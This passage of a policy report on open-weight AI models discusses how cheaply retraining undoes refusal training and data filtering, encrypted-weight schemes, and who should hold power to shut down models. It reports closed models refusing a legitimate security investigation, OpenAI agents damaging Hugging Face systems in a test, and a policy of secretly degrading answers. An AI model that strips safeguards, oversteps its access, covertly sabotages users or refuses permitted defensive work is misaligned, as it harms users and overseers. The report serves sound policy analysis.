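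But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of what the models originally trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run takes about ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text and some skill in machine learning. Kimi K3 uses about 15 times as many weights for each token, so the same run would cost roughly $750 in computing, or more if a larger model needed more text.

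Maiwald and colleagues also tested models that work with proteins instead of words. Developers usually publish such models as open weights, and people could misuse them to design dangerous viruses. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses, and the effect was greater in larger models. Retraining on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Retraining the largest model, which has three billion weights, cost at most about $80.

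| Safeguard | What researchers tested | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training, some with extra defences | 21 language models (Hossain and colleagues) | At least one of nine attacks worked on each |
| Removing a skill after training | Perl programming, model with 8 billion weights (Proud and Fram) | Eight examples restored at least half |
| Leaving out biology text | Model with 6.9 billion weights (O'Brien and colleagues) | Up to 10,000 steps; under $100 |
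| Leaving out viral proteins | Protein model with 3 billion weights (Maiwald and colleagues) | 12 to 20 hours on one H100; $47 to $79 |

Filtering also did not stop O'Brien and colleagues' models from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example from a web search. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of such text, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked once the models were retrained and then given the information in a prompt.

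Filtering training data lightly may also achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model did about as well on biology as one trained on the full amount. Casper and colleagues think filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science. They consider it an open question whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

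These safeguards are still worth having if they require little computing, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtering needed less than 1% of the computing used for training. The safeguards would stop people who lack the skill or patience to retrain a model, but only until someone posted a retrained copy.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer could in principle publish encrypted weights that only approved chips can read. Each chip would store a key in a tamper-resistant part and decrypt the weights internally, so a copy on any other machine would be useless. If the keys expired, the developer or a regulator could stop the model everywhere by refusing to renew them. This would restore much of the control that developers normally give up when they publish weights.

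The technology is at an early stage, and Barnett and colleagues rated it in 2025 as lacking a working prototype.

Even a working version would have serious limits. The owner of a chip can attack it for months in private, and anyone who extracted the decrypted weights could post them publicly. Other developers could still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. The scheme also would not affect models already available as ordinary files. If the chip prevented users from inspecting or retraining the model, researchers and businesses would lose much of what they value in open weights.

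### Defences that assume the model stays available

Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to shift from the model to everyone around it. Some of the most useful measures do not involve the model.

**Patching software.** A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous once people have fixed them. Someone has to find each flaw, write and test a fix, and install it on every affected machine. AI can speed up the first two steps considerably, but a hospital may still have to wait to install the fix until it can safely turn off its equipment.

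**Screening DNA orders.** A model can explain how to make a virus, but a person still needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Tse and colleagues mention making such checks mandatory as one way to prevent AI-assisted misuse of biology. The checks work whichever model the customer used. However, a customer might split an order among several companies, use a supplier that does no checks, or request a new sequence that the screening software does not recognise.

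**Tracking derivatives.** A developer can train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask a suspected derivative the same question. This fingerprint might identify a renamed copy that a search for identical files would miss. Tse and colleagues warn that such signals are harder to preserve in open-weight models. They also suggest watching public derivatives, and checking similar closed models for patterns of abuse that might also occur on private copies. These methods don't remove copies, but they can help hosts and defenders know what to look for.

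### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Defenders may also need the same kind of AI as attackers. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, leading closed models blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

GLM-5.2 helped staff reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, staff did not have to send those passwords and keys to another company.

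Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser, used the case to argue that the United States should not limit its models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face said the case was not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Its employee Jeff Boudier published a guide to doing so four days later (Boudier, 2026, *Be Ready Before the Attack*).

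The case is good evidence that a safeguard can obstruct legitimate defence, but it doesn't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because GLM-5.2 analysed an attack and did not stop it. Zhang doubts that they do, since an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to guard against all of them. Developers of closed models could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less. The developer could still cut off a customer, but each team would need approval before an emergency and would have to send its data outside its own organisation.

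### How much time defenders get

In hacking, open-weight models lag by roughly four to seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Mythos 5 about five months after Anthropic released it. Suppose defenders have 150 days and spend 30 finding a flaw and 30 writing and testing a fix. That leaves 90 days to install it. If half of the remaining machines install it every 30 days, 12.5% are still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives. If it takes a year for half of them to install it, 84% are still vulnerable.

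The result is very sensitive to the gap. If it were only 64 days, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro's initial lag on a general index, defenders would have four days for installation, and 91% of machines would still be vulnerable even in the faster group.

A few months are therefore probably enough to protect phones, browsers and cloud services that update automatically. That is too little time to protect factory controllers, medical devices and other equipment that owners rarely update, or software whose maker has gone out of business. It is also too little for most preparations against a biological attack, such as passing a law on DNA screening, developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment. Governments would have to begin those before any model had the dangerous ability.

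Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more optimistic about the danger of an AI takeover. It argues that if the leading closed models are trustworthy, they will have about six months to warn people and plan a defence before open-weight models catch up. It presents human misuse, including hacking and bioterrorism, as a greater concern.

Extra time hardly helps against some harms because there is nothing to patch. Casper and colleagues write that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual images of children. No software update can protect a child from being depicted in these images, though the police can pursue the people who make them and hosts can remove the altered models.

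Defenders also lose time whenever they cannot use the best closed model. In June, approved organisations went two weeks without Mythos 5, about a tenth of the time they had before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up.

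## Should anyone be able to shut down every copy?

Nobody can shut down every copy of a published model today, and people disagree over whether anyone should be able to. Those who want such a power mainly worry about models that could escape human control, or help someone make a biological weapon or break into important computers. Those who oppose it fear that a government or company would use it against critics, competitors or other countries. Dividing the power among several bodies could make abuse less likely, and need not slow an emergency response if officials could order a short suspension first and justify it afterwards.

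### Protection from governments

American officials issued the June order against Anthropic, but people in other countries lost access to the models too. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that a British member of parliament, Al Carns, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that if others control a country's infrastructure, they can unplug it. The European AI Forum, an industry group, complained that Europeans had no warning, no right of appeal and no veto.

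The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) gives two older examples. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after an American executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under American sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. Neither case involved dangerous software. A government that could shut down every copy of an AI model might use that power for similar purposes.

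Many European politicians now want "sovereign AI", meaning that a country controls the models, machines and data it relies on. In June, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. But the French council points out that hosting American services on French soil would not stop the US government from cutting them off. A closed model running in Paris still depends on a company that must obey American orders, whereas a French hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could keep using it.

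This protection is incomplete, since the hospital would still need chips and, eventually, a newer model. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen, quoted in The Decoder, warns that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing weights. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can build a competitor to Mythos. He would secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by trade threats. A contract alone would not have protected anyone in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised customers. The threat of retaliation might have made officials more cautious.

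### Protection from suppliers and concentrated power

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's July letter against broad restrictions on open models, makes a similar argument about companies. Customers who can run a model themselves are not locked into one provider and keep what they have built on it. If everyone relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure.

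The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. This is a reasonable answer for hacking, but the letter does not discuss biological weapons, which a society may need years to prepare for.

Most of the signatories stand to gain from open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to people who run their own models. Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out machines, Hugging Face and Fireworks host models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that build on them. OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell closed models but publish some weights, also signed. Anthropic did not sign. None of this makes the letter wrong, and companies that sell closed models would gain from restrictions on open ones. The French council suspects large technology companies of stressing the dangers of AI to justify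 their control over it.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks, which signed the letter, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects to letting a few companies decide who may work on the best models. He cites an Anthropic policy under which the company could secretly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski objects mainly to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make.

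Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a publicly and privately funded research commons, where independent scientists could work with leading models. This would spread expertise more widely. The proposal does not address what the commons should do if one of its models proved too dangerous to share.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made a more sweeping argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He claims that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on safety must therefore, he argues, keep the full model from the public and allow access only through a restricted service. The few people with the full model would then have a great advantage over everyone else, and others would try to steal it or take over the organisations that held it. If AI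 became powerful enough, whoever held the full model could become more powerful than any state. Enforcing the restrictions might also require governments to monitor personal computers.

Howard would regulate risky uses instead, arguing that a model cannot cause harm until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument, since OpenAI's agents did the damage during an internal test, before any product existed for a regulator to examine. Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. That looks far too confident now that people can download models able to carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network.

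### The case for being able to withdraw a model

Regulators recall cars and medicines because tests before sale miss some faults. A society that cannot withdraw a dangerous AI model has to get every release decision right the first time. Mike Litvinenko, who runs the company Eximion, warns in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* that without a shutdown power, people may discover a limit only after a model has crossed it.

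Supporters of restriction usually focus on a few abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 white paper that Howard was answering, suggested withholding dangerous capabilities from open release until developers could show that deployment was safe. It also raised concerns about models that might deceive the people overseeing them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would test new models for hacking, biological and deceptive abilities.

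Even some critics of central control accept part of this case. The political scientist Allison Stanger opposes both private control of AI and secret government control, but says in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) that it is irresponsible to give an unverified stranger a model that could substantially help to make a pathogen. Stanger would require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and leave the rest open to everyone.

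The case for withdrawing a model is strongest when it has an ability that few models have and that could kill many people before anyone could prepare. The case is weaker for a model that can hack as well as Mythos 5, because an equivalent open-weight model already exists.

Supporters can also argue that a government can lift a restriction later, but nobody can take back published weights. Howard replies that concentrated power is hard to undo too, because those who hold it can use it to stay in charge.

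### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, does not want its supplier to be able to stop a system it buys. Anthropic's models were the first of their kind on the department's classified networks. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders' alarm when they realised how much they relied on Anthropic and that they could lose access.

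Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in defence work.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designations in two courts because they relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.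 The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way.

The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that this required hostile intent. The majority disagreed and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court. By CCIA's account, Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop deliberate, deceptive sabotage. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,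 which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November.

The ruling conflicts with proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to stop their own systems. That control can protect the public from a faulty model, but it could also make a military buyer distrust the developer. The court did not need to find that Anthropic could remotely switch Claude off during a battle. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" and said the Pentagon would still worry about an unpredictable model.

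### What the Pentagon did next

The Pentagon responded by finding more suppliers. In May, it signed agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks, according to *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office. The companies include Nvidia and Reflection, which make open-weight models. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told Breaking Defense (2026) that relying on any one partner was irresponsible and described open source as "a new effort" for the department.

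Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, explains why open weights might appeal to a government. A government that has the weights can keep using the model even if the supplier withdraws it, changes its terms or goes bankrupt. It can also retrain the model to remove refusals it dislikes. Grogan goes too far in saying open models have reached the level of the best closed ones, since most estimates put them months behind. A military that wants the most capable model may therefore still have to rent it.

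So far, the Pentagon has mostly replaced one closed supplier with several. In September, Michael said that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude, and that users of its Maven targeting system had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, doubted in October that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they cite of trouble removing Claude date from March. Their stronger point is that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, even though taxpayers funded it. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee such systems.

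The American government thus wants to be able to cut others off from AI without being cut off itself. Other governments probably want the same, which will make it hard to agree on a switch that works on everyone.

### Ways to divide the power

Ryoji Morii, who runs the company Insynergy, told TechRound that a shutdown power can be too concentrated, which invites abuse, or too widely spread, which makes it useless in an emergency. Litvinenko would give it to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Neither gave a detailed plan, but existing cases give some idea of how each safeguard might work.

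**Court orders.** The law behind the Pentagon's designation normally requires officials to put their reasons in writing, find that no milder measure is reasonably available, and let the supplier respond. In an urgent case, they can act first and hear the supplier later. The supplier then has 60 days to go to court. The court took four weeks to refuse Anthropic's request to suspend the designation and 200 days from the company's petition to decide the case, despite agreeing to expedite it. Waiting for a ruling would be far too slow if a model were helping someone attack a power grid. Letting officials act first and courts review the decision later is fast enough for emergencies, but a company could lose its customers before it won. Courts may also defer heavily to officials on national security, or disagree with each other, as they did in this case.

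Officials can act faster if they have already agreed which test results or incidents justify a shutdown. Publishing those criteria also lets outsiders check whether an order meets them. In June, the government did not explain its concern in detail, and Stanger objects that the tests that decide which models come under the government's voluntary review scheme are classified. But a published list may miss a new danger, and a developer could design a model to stay just below a threshold.

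**Time limits.** An order could lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court or another body renewed it. This would not delay a shutdown, and it would limit the damage from a mistaken one. But two weeks without a model could be enough to harm a rival or silence a critic before an election. If the danger were real and the reviewers were slow, the model would come back too soon. An emergency order should also suspend a model without destroying its weights, because nobody could undo that if the order proved unjustified.

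Suppose a shutdown needs the consent of several of five bodies, and each has a 90% chance of promptly approving a justified shutdown and a 20% chance of approving an abusive one. If they decide independently, the chances that each kind of shutdown is approved depend heavily on how many bodies must agree.

| Who must agree | Chance of a justified shutdown | Chance of an abusive one |
|---|---|---|
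| One body acting alone | 90% | 20% |
| Any one of the five | Over 99.9% | 67% |
| Any three of the five | 99% | 6% |
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |

Requiring three of the five to agree is better on both counts than trusting one. These numbers are invented, and the advantage disappears if the bodies are not independent, for example if all five took orders from the same president or relied on the same mistaken intelligence report.

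Stanger cites Facebook's Oversight Board as an example of weak independence. Facebook set up the board in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting it. Stanger expects the same problem with Hassabis's standards body, which is modeled on an industry-funded financial regulator.

The bodies would also have to represent the people affected. Five American agencies could follow every rule and still cut off European hospitals. Giving Europe a veto would prevent that, but it would also let Europe block an urgently needed shutdown. A compromise would let one country suspend a model for a few days but require other countries' consent to extend the suspension.

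These safeguards can be combined. Two independent bodies might order a three-day suspension under published criteria, which would lapse unless a court and a wider group renewed it. Such an order could reach developers and large hosts. Extending it to private copies would require control over the chips people own, and abuse of that power would do much more harm.

### Facts and values in dispute

Evidence could settle some of the disagreement, including how much current models help someone make a biological weapon, whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, and how often governments would misuse a shutdown power. The June order and the Pentagon dispute provide some evidence on misuse, but observers disagree about whether either was an abuse.

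Suppose everyone agreed that a universal shutdown power would prevent a disaster once every 100 years and that somebody would abuse it once every ten years. The power would be worth having only if the disaster were more than ten times as bad as a typical abuse. No experiment can determine how much political repression, or how many people losing access to AI, would be as bad as a given number of deaths. Someone who has lived under a repressive government might reasonably give a different answer from someone who works on pandemics.

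People also disagree about who has the right to decide, and better tests of dangerous abilities would not resolve this. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over both which military uses of Claude to allow and which of them should set the limits. The appeals court's majority held that in a republic, the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Konwinski and Stanger want many more people to have a say, and a European who cannot vote in American elections has a further reason to object.
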